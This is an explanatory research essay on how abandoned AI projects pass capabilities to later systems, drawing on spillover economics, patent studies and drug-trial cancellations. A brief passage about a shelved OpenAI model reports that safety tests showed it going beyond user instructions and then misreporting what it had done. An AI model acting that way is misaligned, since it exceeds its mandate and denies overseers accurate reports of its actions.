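# Capability spillovers from abandoned AI projects and what they mean for forecasting

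## What is an abandoned AI project, and what can it leave behind?

Companies, universities and governments sometimes abandon AI projects before finishing a system, because a method performs badly, a budget shrinks or a regulator objects. The researchers may still publish what they found or take their skills to another employer, which may make a system built years later more capable. How often this happens matters for forecasting, because a forecaster who assumes cancelled projects contribute nothing will expect slower progress than one who thinks most of the work is reused. It also matters for proposals to pause AI development, since a pause would halt many projects at once. Nobody has directly measured how often it happens in AI. The evidence comes from other industries and from individual AI cases, and neither is a close substitute for direct measurement.

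An *abandoned project* is one whose owner stopped building or using it before it met its stated aim, or closed it as a separate effort. A *capability spillover* is a contribution from one project to what a later AI system can do. Economists usually use "spillover" only for benefits to someone other than whoever paid for the research. For AI capabilities, it is more useful to include later systems from the same organisation, because a forecast of what AI can do does not depend on who builds it.

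This notion of abandonment is close to the one in *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations drop AI systems. Chappidi and Singh define abandonment as any decision to stop building or using a system, from early data collection to the years after launch. They distinguish it from non-development, the decision not to build a proposed system, which leaves little behind except the proposal.

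### Why projects end

Some projects are abandoned because the approach fails. One practitioner who answered Chappidi and Singh's survey had tried to identify high-risk labour operations with clustering, a technique that sorts data into groups without labelled examples. The team gave up partly because it could not measure what it wanted to detect. A project like this mainly leaves behind a negative result, meaning evidence that something does not work.

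Other projects stop because the money or computing power goes elsewhere, though the approach may be sound. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in March 2026 after high running costs and trouble keeping users, according to Сизов (2026), in *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується*, a Ukrainian-language list of closed AI products. When a project stops for lack of resources, outsiders learn very little about whether its method was good.

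An owner can also move the work into another product. OpenAI shut down its web browser Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than a year after launch, and moved the most useful features into ChatGPT. It did the same with Operator, an agent that browsed the web on a user's behalf. A count of discontinued products would include both, even though almost all of their capabilities remain in ChatGPT.

Owners also withhold some capable systems for safety or legal reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The tests had shown that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).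 OpenAI presumably still has the trained model, the recipe for it and the test results.

Finally, a project may stop because it reached its aim. A team that hits its target score on a test and then disbands has completed its project rather than abandoned it. The two cases can look alike from outside, since in both the code stops changing and the staff move on.

The mix of these cases largely determines any spillover rate. Absorbed projects pass something on almost by definition, and completed ones usually do, so a sample full of either will make abandonment look far more productive than a sample of failed approaches would. The cases are hard to sort because owners do not always give all their reasons for ending a project. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, warned of misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that Stanford's public statement on withdrawing it mentioned only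 the cost of upkeep.

### What survives

Written results are the easiest remains of an abandoned project to trace. A later team reads a paper, patent or internal report and adopts the method. Competitors can do this too if the owner published the results. Otherwise, the method is available only to people with access to the internal documents.

Code and data often have uses beyond the original project. A labelled dataset or a program for running tests may suit a project with a very different goal, although old code often needs repair before it will run. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, can save more work than either. Developers can continue training from them or use the old model's outputs to train a new one. If a model was withheld, its weights may be the most valuable thing left, and the owner has most reason to keep them private.

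People carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has fully written down, such as which settings make a training run unstable or which promising result turned out to be a bug. They sometimes leave before a project closes. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the chatbot company Character.AI in 2021. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring the founders back, as Сизов recounts, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A study that tracked staff only from the date of bankruptcy would miss the most important move, the founders' return to Google two years earlier.

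Negative results help in a different way, by saving others a wasted attempt. There is some evidence for this outside AI. *Do firms really learn from failure?* (Love, Roper and Vahter, 2020) cites a study of orbital launches between 1957 and 2004 in which a firm's launches were less likely to fail the more failures other firms had experienced. But a disappointing training run is much easier to hide than a rocket explosion, so the launch result may well overstate how much AI developers learn from one another's failures.

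The last thing an abandoned project can leave behind is compute, the processing power it was using. Chips that served a cancelled product can go to another team the next day. Compute that the project has already used can't be recovered, and only what people learned from it can carry over.

An abandoned project's counterfactual contribution is the part of a later advance that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the project. This is harder to determine than whether a later system contains something the project left behind. If three laboratories were working on the same idea, losing one laboratory's records would set the field back very little, even if the surviving documents clearly trace the later advance to that laboratory.

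### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Forecasters usually break AI progress into inputs, and a spillover has to affect progress through one of them. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. For frontier language models, the most capable of their time, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods, which researchers measure by how much less training compute a given capability requires. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

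Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute this year and 500 units next year, and over that year better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. The 500 units now do what 1,500 would have done with the old methods, so effective compute has risen 15-fold. If one idea from a cancelled project supplied a factor of 1.2 within that threefold gain, then without it methods would have improved only 2.5-fold, and effective compute would have reached 1,250 units. The factor of 1.2 is invented, but a knowledge spillover would enter such a calculation in this way, as one of the factors that make up the improvement in methods.

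The growth rates of 5 and 3 are realistic, though published figures vary. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

The algorithmic factor is the least certain of these, and most knowledge spillovers would act through it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 2x to 6x per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3x to 60x. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale and compared it with training compute. Their central estimate was 6x per year, but estimates from the three model families they used for calibration ranged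 from 1x to 50x. A value of 1x would mean there was no algorithmic progress for abandoned projects to have contributed to.

A single multiplier may also be the wrong way to describe an improvement, because the gain can depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy performance threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other changes they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. They extrapolate that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

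If a few large ideas drive most progress, the typical abandoned project seems likely to contribute almost nothing and a rare one a great deal, so an average rate would describe neither. A team that drops an idea after testing it on small models may also have recorded a negative result that would not hold at a larger scale. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute past gains largely to many small changes that add up, and on that view modest contributions from ordinary projects would count for more.

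### What the recorded cases look like

Chappidi and Singh provide the most direct study of abandoned AI systems as a group. They used the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records the developer's or operator's response for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not concern an AI system or whose owner had only changed the system or brought it back, which left 91 cases of abandonment. The owner abandoned the system after deployment in 77 of these cases (85%), and ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91.

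Dividing 91 by 2,109 gives about 4%, but this is not an abandonment rate because the database holds incidents that somebody noticed and reported. It therefore leans heavily towards systems that were already in use and had caused public trouble. A research project that a laboratory dropped without publicity would almost never appear there.

To find less publicised cases, the two researchers surveyed practitioners recruited through professional networks. Twenty-eight gave usable answers and described 12 abandoned systems, only one of which had reached deployment. In the paper's case-by-case appendix, all twelve cases involve technical difficulties, such as missing data or poor performance. Seven involve organisational reasons and six a shortage of resources, while only three involve an ethical concern. Twelve cases from volunteers are not enough to support percentages, but they differ enough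 from those in the database to suggest that public records give a misleading idea of why most AI projects end.

Chappidi and Singh also conclude that abandoned systems are likely to be revived. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe and then continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Many survey respondents said their organisation would probably return to the project if it had more time or staff.

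This is a qualitative finding, and the paper gives no revival rate. The authors excluded revived systems from the 91 and do not say how many of the 52 rejected entries were revivals. Revival is also narrower than spillover, because an owner who switches the same system back on restores a capability rather than adding to a new one. Three of the respondents' organisations found it cheaper or easier to buy a tool or outsource the work, and in such cases the old project may not have contributed to anything later.

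### Why corporate failure figures say little about frontier research

Much larger numbers appear in the business press, the best known being 42%. Сизов gives it as the share of AI initiatives that companies abandon, but in the source, S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), it is the share of *companies* that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The figure for projects is 46%, the share of trial projects that the average organisation scrapped before production. This figure is based on respondents' own estimates and is averaged across organisations, so a firm with two trials presumably counts as much as a firm with two hundred.

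Lazzaro (2025), in *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail*, correctly reports the figure as a share of companies but dates it to 2025 "so far", whereas S&P Global ran the survey in October and November 2024. Hanselman and Johnston (2026), in *Next in Tech*, introduce a newer edition of the survey, but their public summary does not give a new abandonment rate.

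Other figures differ because they measure different things. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) reports a survey by the vendor CambrianEdge.ai, which found that 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives. According to heise online's *Market researchers*, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would drop at least 30% of generative AI projects by the end of 2025. Estimates for innovation in general don't provide a firmer baseline. Love and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of the share of innovative projects that fail, wholly or in part, range from 40% to 90%.

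These surveys cover organisations' use of AI, so better measurement would not make them informative about frontier research. S&P Global (2025) questioned IT and business staff at organisations in North America and Europe, and the obstacles to generative AI they named most often were privacy, security and cost. Gartner (2026) found that the uses of AI that IT leaders most often pursue include detecting cyberattacks and automating the IT help desk. An insurer that gives up on a claims chatbot after a trial has usually been adapting a model that another company trained. The insurer learns about its own data, customers and staff, and little changes for the company that trained the model. A cancelled training run at a frontier developer can yield knowledge about how to train models, but none of these surveys covers such runs.

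## How large are research spillovers, and do the estimates include failures?

Economists have spent decades estimating how much one firm's research benefits other firms. None of the main estimates isolates abandoned projects, but together they are the best available guide to how much useful knowledge spreads beyond whoever paid for it.

Economists usually express the size of research spillovers using two rates of return. The *private return* to research is the yearly gain to the firm that does it, per dollar spent. The *social return* is the yearly gain to the whole economy, including that firm, per dollar spent. If a firm spends $1 million on research and this raises the economy's output by $550,000 a year, the social return is 55%.

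The gains to everyone else are hard to find. An engineer who reads a competitor's patent and avoids a dead end doesn't report it, so economists have to infer such benefits from how firms perform.

### Measuring who can learn from whom

In 1986 the economist Adam Jaffe proposed a method of measuring spillovers based on patents. Patent offices sort inventions into technology classes, so an economist can describe each firm by the share of its patents in each class. Two firms with similar shares probably work on similar problems, so each should find the other's discoveries easier to use.

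Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, apply this method with 426 classes. They treat each firm's list of shares as a vector and measure the closeness of two firms by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With only two classes, if firm A's shares are a₁ and a₂ and firm B's are b₁ and b₂, the formula is:

closeness = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

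Closeness is 1 if two firms have identical shares and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm's research stock is roughly its accumulated research spending. Its *spillover pool* is the sum of all other firms' research stocks, each multiplied by the two firms' closeness.

Suppose the two classes are chips and software. Firm A has 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software, firm B has half in each, and firm C has only software patents. The closeness of A and B is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (√0.68 × √0.5), or about 0.86. The closeness of A and C is 0.2 / √0.68, or about 0.24. If B's research stock is $100 million and C's is $200 million, A's pool is 0.86 × $100 million + 0.24 × $200 million, or about $134 million. C's stock is twice as large as B's but adds only about half as much to A's pool.

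The pool measures the research a firm could learn from. Economists estimate how much firms actually learn by checking whether they become more productive, file more patents or gain market value when their pools grow, after accounting for the firms' own research.

The cosine treats every pair of different patent classes as unrelated, so a firm that patents only in "computer processing" and another that patents only in "computer input/output" would have a closeness of zero. Later versions of the method correct this by treating two classes as close if the same firms often patent in both.

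### Separating knowledge from competition

A firm's research can also harm nearby firms. If a competitor's research leads to a better product, a firm may both learn from it and lose customers to it. A study with a single measure of closeness would mix the two effects.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) dealt with this in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* by building a second pool, using data on 705 listed US firms from the early 1980s to 2001. It has the same form as Jaffe's pool but measures closeness by the industries in which firms make their sales. The two measures often differ. A company that makes sensors for cars and one that makes sensors for hospitals may have similar patents and no customers in common, so research by one should help the other without taking its business.

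Cause and effect were still hard to separate. A surge in demand for a technology could raise both research spending and productivity at all the firms that use it, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that the benefits from shared knowledge clearly outweighed the losses from competition. They estimated that research had a social return of 55% and a private return of about 21%.

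Lucking and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and financial data up to 2015, although their patent data stop in 2006. They found a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, a ratio of about four to one. The calculation behind these figures is short:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 0.136

The first number, 2.345, is the median firm's output divided by its research stock. A firm's output rises by 0.015% when its own research stock grows by 1%, and by 0.231% when its spillover pool grows by 1%. The 0.086 measures how much market value firms lose when their competitors do more research. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of that loss is output lost to those competitors.

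About three quarters of the private return therefore consists of business taken from competitors, which does not improve any technology. The 0.231 matters more for a question about capabilities than the ratio of social to private returns does. Multiplying it by 2.345 gives an estimate that a dollar of research raises other firms' output by about 54 cents a year.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that all firms are the same size and have the same links to one another. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms has lower social returns, because those firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use the results.

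A social return of 58% measures the value of what others gain from research, not the share of research that other firms reuse. A handful of widely used ideas could produce all of that value. Similarly, the ratio of four to one doesn't mean that three quarters of a firm's ideas reach other firms.

The estimates are fairly stable over time. Using the ratio of research to output for the whole US economy, Lucking and colleagues put the social return at about 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015. The main exception is the dot-com decade of 1995 to 2004, when the estimated effect of the knowledge pool on firms' market value was 48% larger. They think this reflects investors' enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research. Estimates of AI spillovers based on recent share prices would have the same problem.

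### What newer estimates add

The most informative recent study, *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024), compares spillovers from government-funded and private research, using data on listed firms and their patents from 1950 to 2020. Some patent examiners approve more applications than others, and applications are assigned to examiners largely by chance. The number of patented inventions in a firm's field therefore depends partly on luck, and Dyèvre uses this variation to estimate the effect of spillovers. Spillovers from public research raised firms' productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research.

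Other studies also suggest that research spillovers are large. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, use a social return of 140% to 210% for government research outside defence. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, roughly calculate that the worldwide returns to such research are about twice those within the United States.

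These figures are much higher than the 55% for private research, but the two are compatible. *May 2025 Updates* (2025), part of New Things Under the Sun's continually revised literature review, reports that Fieldhouse and Mertens weight the returns by share of US research spending since the Second World War. Private research made up 54% of spending, with a return of 55%; defence research made up 26%, with a return of 25%; and other government research made up 20%, with a return of 175%. The weighted average is 71%, close to the 67% that other economists had reached by a completely different method, described below.

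That 2025 reconciliation takes its 55% from Bloom and colleagues, so it still depends on data that end in 2001. A social return of 55% to 60% is probably still the best single estimate for private research, but the uncertainty is large. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of recent evidence, finds little consensus about the size of the benefits or how to measure spillovers.

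Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a spillover. Some knowledge reaches other firms through deals, such as licences, in which they pay the firm that produced it. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, collected data on such deals between listed US firms and found that accounting for them narrows the gap between social and private returns.

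Much of the knowledge also spreads without being cited. Innovation Growth Lab describes work by Myers and Lanahan on US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. They compared the text of the funding announcements with descriptions of patent classes to look for extra patents on the same topics, whether or not those patents cited the funded work. For every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced about three more. Citations alone would have missed roughly half of the spillovers, which is a reason for caution about any study that uses citations to trace a failed project's ideas.

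### Failed projects are already in the average

Suppose that half of firm B's $100 million in the worked example above went to projects that B later abandoned. Firm A's spillover pool would still be $134 million, because the research stock counts the dollars spent whether or not the projects succeeded. Bloom and colleagues and Lucking and colleagues therefore include failures in their estimates without having to identify them.

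Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, make the same point about the whole economy. Older studies often picked one successful technology and compared its development cost with its benefits. They rarely covered failures, so they may have overstated the typical return. Jones and Summers instead divide the long-run growth rate of US income per person, 1.8% a year, by the share of national income spent on research, 2.7%, which gives the 67% return mentioned above. The 2.7% covers all US research spending, including failed projects ("dry holes") and duplicated work. This simple calculation assumes that research causes all productivity growth. When Jones and Summers relax that assumption, the return falls but stays high.

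Failures therefore don't need to be added to these averages separately, but the averages don't show how much a failed project contributes. Suppose every firm abandons half of its research, measured by cost. Other firms would gain the average of 54 cents a year per dollar of research if abandoned and completed projects each contributed 54 cents, but also if completed projects contributed $1.08 and abandoned ones contributed nothing. The spillover pools, the firms' growth and the final estimate would be the same in both cases.

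To tell these possibilities apart, an economist would have to split each firm's research stock into completed and abandoned work and estimate a separate effect for each, but company accounts normally give only a total. Patents don't help much, because a failed project may never produce one. Jaffe's method then assigns the project's cost to the patent classes of the firm's other projects, which may be the wrong ones.

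The average spillover is a reasonable first estimate of what a research project will contribute to others before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the owner abandons the project, the estimate should usually fall, by an amount that depends on why the project ended.

### Do the estimates apply to AI?

There is a decent case that the spillover estimates apply to AI, at least roughly. Any number of firms can use an idea at once, in AI as much as in chemicals or electronics, and AI developers very likely learn from each other's research as firms in other fields do. The estimates also draw on many industries and stayed about the same over thirty years of major change in computing.

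The size of the effect in AI is hard to estimate from these studies because they measure output in dollars, and there is no accepted way to convert a social return into a gain in algorithmic progress or effective compute. AI research also differs from the research in these samples in several ways that affect how much others learn.

Frontier laboratories publish less about their methods than they used to, which reduces spillovers. The high returns to public research are therefore a particularly poor guide to these laboratories' spillovers. Dyèvre found that publicly funded patents are more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications, and that patents in a wider range of fields cite them. De Souza and colleagues list openly accessible science among the likely ways American research raises growth abroad. Estimates for private research are a better guide to a laboratory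 that keeps its methods secret, but even they may be too high, because every firm in Lucking and colleagues' sample had applied for at least one patent, and a published patent has to describe the invention.

The smaller role of patents in AI could make spillovers larger or smaller. A firm that relies on secrecy discloses less, but a competitor that works out the method for itself is free to use it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. The effect on measurement is clearer. If patents are a poor guide to what a laboratory works on, Jaffe's closeness measure will contain a lot of noise, and noise of this kind usually makes an estimated effect look smaller than it is.

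Frontier AI developers are also close to one another in both technology and products. Lucking and colleagues could separate the effects of knowledge and competition because the two pools were only moderately correlated in their data (0.43). In a sample of only frontier AI developers, the correlation would probably be much higher, and the method might not be able to separate the two effects at all.

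Staff who move quickly between AI companies increase spillovers because they take unpublished know-how with them. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) examines worker movement as one of the channels through which academic research benefits nearby companies. Sometimes the new employer pays the old one, as Google did when it licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Such a deal counts as a capability spillover if the knowledge improves a later system, though an economist may classify it as a market transaction. Where these deals are common, the gap between social and private returns will understate how much knowledge moves.

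Copying from released products also raises the average spillover. Competitors can study how a model behaves, imitate its features and sometimes train their own models on its outputs. But they can't do this with a project abandoned before release, and a laboratory that no longer publishes its successful methods is unlikely to publish its failed ones. For AI, then, the average spillover could well be higher than in the older data and the contribution of abandoned projects to other companies lower. Less knowledge should be lost within the company that ran the project, because its researchers can still consult the code and results.

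## How often is the knowledge of a failed project used again?

Industry-wide averages include failed research but can't isolate its contribution. A smaller group of studies follows individual failures, mostly of disk-drive makers, startups and experimental drugs. These studies suggest that other firms fairly often use knowledge from a failed project or company, as long as somebody wrote it down. They don't give a single rate because each uses a different sign of reuse, and none of these signs is reliable on its own.

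### Patents whose owners have gone

When a company closes, competitors can still read its patents. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, examined whether competitors build on those patents less after the closure. They studied 57 makers of hard disk drives and the 5,179 disk-drive patents that these firms applied for between 1976 and 1997. For each year up to 1999, they counted each patent's *forward citations*, meaning references to it in other firms' later patents. Forty of the 57 firms left the industry during the study, not counting firms that left because another company acquired them.

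While still in business, the firms that later left received about as many citations per patent as the firms that survived, so their technology was probably not much worse. Citations to their patents dropped after they left. In the raw data, patents of departed firms received 18% to 40% fewer citations than patents of surviving firms in each of the first eleven years after application. After Hoetker and Agarwal adjusted for differences between firms and between patents, the average fall was 9%, or about 0.05 citations a year. The average patent received only 0.55 citations a year from other firms.

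Citations to a firm's patents fell after it left the industry, but they stayed clearly above zero until about twenty years after application, and the gap with other patents faded with time. One firm, Prairietek, made disk drives for only five years, but one of its patents received 106 citations in the eight years after the firm left.

Hoetker and Agarwal explain the fall in citations by suggesting that a working firm serves as a template. Competitors can watch which inventions the firm develops further, drops or turns into products, and this helps them understand what its patents are good for. When the firm closes, they lose this guidance, even though the text of the patents doesn't change. If this explanation is right, citations should fall most for inventions that depend most on unwritten, in-house knowledge.

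That is roughly what they found. Some patents refer mainly to the same firm's earlier patents, which suggests that they drew heavily on what the firm already knew. The estimates imply that a patent with only such references lost about 31% more of its citations after the firm exited than a patent with none. Patents from older firms also lost more. Each additional inventor raised a patent's expected citations by 3.4% while the firm was active but lowered them by 1.6% after it exited, perhaps because knowledge spread across a large team is hard to put back together.

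Two other possible explanations for the overall fall in citations would not easily account for why patents based on in-house work lost the most. Competitors might cite a departed firm less because they no longer fear a lawsuit, or because they take its exit as a sign that the technology is obsolete. But citations also fell for firms that left disk drives and carried on in other businesses, and those firms could still sue.

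A more serious problem is that the study follows failed firms, not abandoned projects. A company that went out of business may have patented inventions that worked well and sold for years. The 9% is closer to an estimate of what happens to a sound invention when the organisation behind it disappears. A method that its owner dropped for performing badly would presumably attract less interest, but Hoetker and Agarwal couldn't tell why each firm had left the industry. They also suspect that know-how outside patents is less likely to survive, and cite research on nuclear weapons which found that some tacit knowledge was lost altogether once design work stopped.

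### What a citation can show

US law requires patent applicants to list the earlier inventions they know of, which makes citations a better record of influence than most. They are still noisy, because patent examiners also add references, sometimes to work the inventor had never seen. In Hoetker and Agarwal's fullest model, a firm's exit seems to raise citations in the first three years after an application. They attribute this to examiners, since competitors could hardly have known about most of these applications before the patents were granted.

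Citations can also miss reuse, as the research on energy grants in the previous section showed. Even a genuine citation is little evidence of how much difference the earlier work made. An inventor may cite a patent that saved two years of effort or one that merely describes something similar, and the two look the same in the data.

The most relevant citation study is probably *Learning from successes and failures in pharmaceutical R&D* (Chiou, Magazzini and colleagues, 2016), because it separates failed projects from successful ones. It links patents to the drug projects they protected and compares citations across three groups. Patents on drugs that reached the market received the most citations, followed by patents on drugs that failed in clinical trials, and then patents on compounds with no clinical or preclinical results.

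The comparison with successful drugs is useful because the standard spillover estimates can't be used to compare failed projects with successful ones. It supports the assumption that an abandoned project usually contributes less than a completed one, though clearly more than nothing. The comparison with untested compounds is harder to interpret. Chiou and colleagues think trial data makes a failed drug more useful to other researchers, and that may be right. But companies presumably test the compounds that look promising, so some of the extra citations may reflect that initial promise rather than the trial results.

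Citations to a failed drug's patents dipped just after the project ended and recovered a few years later. Chiou and colleagues also asked a pharmacologist to examine why later patents cited failed projects. The pharmacologist found none that cited a failure as something to avoid. The patents referred to how the compound acted or how it was built.

Patent citations therefore seem to record one kind of reuse, in which a later team builds on part of the earlier work. A team that reads about a failure and decides not to try the same thing has no new invention to patent, so it produces no citation. Any estimate of spillovers based on citations will leave out most of the value of negative results.

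### Why a sale does not prove use

Another approach is to see whether anyone buys what a failed company leaves behind. Serrano and Ziedonis (2018), in *How Redeployable are Patent Assets?*, traced 1,766 US patents that had belonged to 285 venture-backed medical device, semiconductor and software startups, all of which disbanded between 1988 and 2008.

Other companies bought about 70% of the patents held by startups that closed, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF. The share was 86% in semiconductors, 74% in software and 61% in medical devices. Most buyers were operating companies in the same sector, and they most often bought within a year of the startup's closing. Many of the patents stayed in force long afterwards, which means someone kept paying the renewal fees.

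A revised version, *Do patent assets have a second life when startups fail?* (Serrano and Ziedonis, 2025), uses 264 startups and again finds an active market. It distinguishes patents sold on their own from patents that move with an inventor. It also models how the chance of a sale depends on how many buyers and sellers are active and how closely the patent's value is tied to the original company.

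These high sale rates suggest that other firms thought the patents were worth paying for, but they don't show how often the patents were reused. ITIF comes close to treating them as reuse rates when it concludes that a large share of the patents are valuable and only need the right company to apply them.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but the owner doesn't have to use it. Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange, a website on business research, describes two reasons a company may buy one. The company may want to turn the technology into a product, or to build a "fence" of patents around products it already sells, which also gives it some protection against lawsuits. A company with the second motive may never build anything with the technology.

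Renewal fees don't establish whether a failed project's knowledge is used again. Mulotte (2022) notes in *Does resource value influence post acquisition resource redeployment* that a company that acquires another firm has to decide whether to keep paying for each of the acquired firm's patents. It will presumably pay whenever a patent is worth more than the fee, and a patent can easily be worth more if it keeps a competitor out of a profitable market.

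The sale rate can also understate reuse. Engineers can learn from a patent without buying it, and when an owner stops paying the fees, anyone may use the invention for free. Some of the 30% of patents that nobody bought may have been useful in these ways. The share of the startups' patented knowledge that contributed to later products could therefore be higher or lower than 70%.

The sample is also selective. Serrano and Ziedonis cite an estimate that up to 40% of startups financed with venture capital between 1992 and 2009 shut down at a loss, but the study can only follow startups that had obtained patents, and these are more likely to have had something worth selling. An AI project's unpatented assets, such as model weights and training recipes, could also change hands without appearing in patent records.

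### Learning what not to try

To measure the effect of negative results, a researcher has to observe what a firm stopped doing. This is very hard in most industries, but clinical trials come close to making it possible. US drug developers have to register their trials publicly, so outsiders can see who is testing what, and investors and competitors watch closely for cancellations.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used such records to study what a company does with its own project when a competitor ends a similar one. The study followed 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, all in phase II, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

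A project's failure suggests that the technology may not work, but it also leaves more of the market to other companies, so it isn't obvious whether they should continue their own projects. Krieger models this choice as a gamble that a company can quit partway through. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the structure of the model.

Suppose a drug trial would cost a company $100 million and has a 30% chance of success, and a success would be worth $400 million. The expected profit is 0.3 × $400 million − $100 million, or $20 million, so the trial is worth starting. Now suppose a competitor is testing a drug that treats the same disease in the same way, and that drug has a 50% chance of failing when the company has spent only the first $20 million.

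If the competitor fails, the company cuts its own estimated chance of success to 10%, but raises the value of success to $600 million because it would face less competition. Continuing would cost another $80 million and return an expected 0.1 × $600 million, or $60 million, so the company should stop and accept a $20 million loss. If the competitor doesn't fail, the company becomes more confident about the technology but expects more competition. With a 50% chance of success and a payoff of $360 million, it continues and expects a profit on the whole project of 0.5 × $360 million − $100 million, or $80 million.

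Before the trial starts, the expected profit is then 0.5 × (−$20 million) + 0.5 × $80 million, or $30 million. This is $10 million more than if the company had to finish the trial once it started. The whole gain comes from avoiding the second half of a trial that would probably have failed, and the company gets it without seeing the competitor's compound or data.

The effect should depend on what the two projects have in common. The table continues the example from when the company has spent its first $20 million. It also includes what Krieger found in real data over the two quarters after a competitor's failure.

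| Competitor's failed project | Chance of success (example) | Value of success (example) | Expected gain from continuing (example) | Change in the rate of ending projects (Krieger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news yet | 30% | $400m | $40m | – |
| Same disease, same technology | 10% | $600m | −$20m | up 109% |
| Different disease, same technology | 25% | $400m | $20m | up 17% |
| Same disease, different technology | 30% | $600m | $100m | no clear change |

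Two drugs use the "same technology" here if they act on the same biological target in the same way. Krieger reports that same-technology failures, taken together, raised the rate at which companies ended their own projects by 23%. That figure may be an error, because the method used for the paper's other percentages turns the coefficient, 0.274, into about 32%. Either way, the response was much stronger when the drugs were also for the same disease.

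One project's failure can directly influence decisions about similar projects. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained through a $1.25 billion acquisition.

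Companies with similar drugs might discover the same flaw at the same time, so Krieger repeated the analysis with younger projects, most of which would not have finished their first phase II trial, and got similar results. Companies also didn't become more likely to stop their projects in the months before a competitor's announcement, as they probably would have if both had been seeing the same bad signs.

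The 109% increase means that few extra projects ended, because companies officially ended an average of only 1.2% of projects per quarter. Doubling that rate for two quarters means that about 5% of projects end instead of 2.4%. Roughly 19 out of 20 companies carried on for at least six months after the most relevant kind of failure, although some may have stopped work without announcing it. Only about a tenth of the projects ever faced such a failure.

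Krieger's rough calculation leads to a similar conclusion. Without learning from competitors, there would have been 129 fewer cancellations out of 2,550, or about 5%. Other projects would have ended anyway, but later. The learning still moved more than $2 billion of research spending, because trials are expensive. The calculation assumes that companies would have started the same projects with or without this learning. That is unlikely, because a risky project is more attractive when companies know that competitors will reveal useful results.

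The study also does not show that the companies were right to stop. Some may have dropped a good drug because a competitor had tested a similar one badly. In such cases, the spread of a negative result would have done harm, but nobody can count them without knowing how the cancelled drugs would have performed.

Companies did at least give more weight to more relevant news. They showed no response to phase II failures when their own projects were in phase III, the last stage of trials, when a company has better evidence of its own. A single failure in a different disease also influenced them less than several close together.

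Krieger's estimates cover cases where competitors know about a failure and can tell how similar the failed project was to their own. AI developers have no duty to register training runs, so they often won't know that a competitor's project has failed or how similar it was to their own work.

### Why firms may learn little from their own failures

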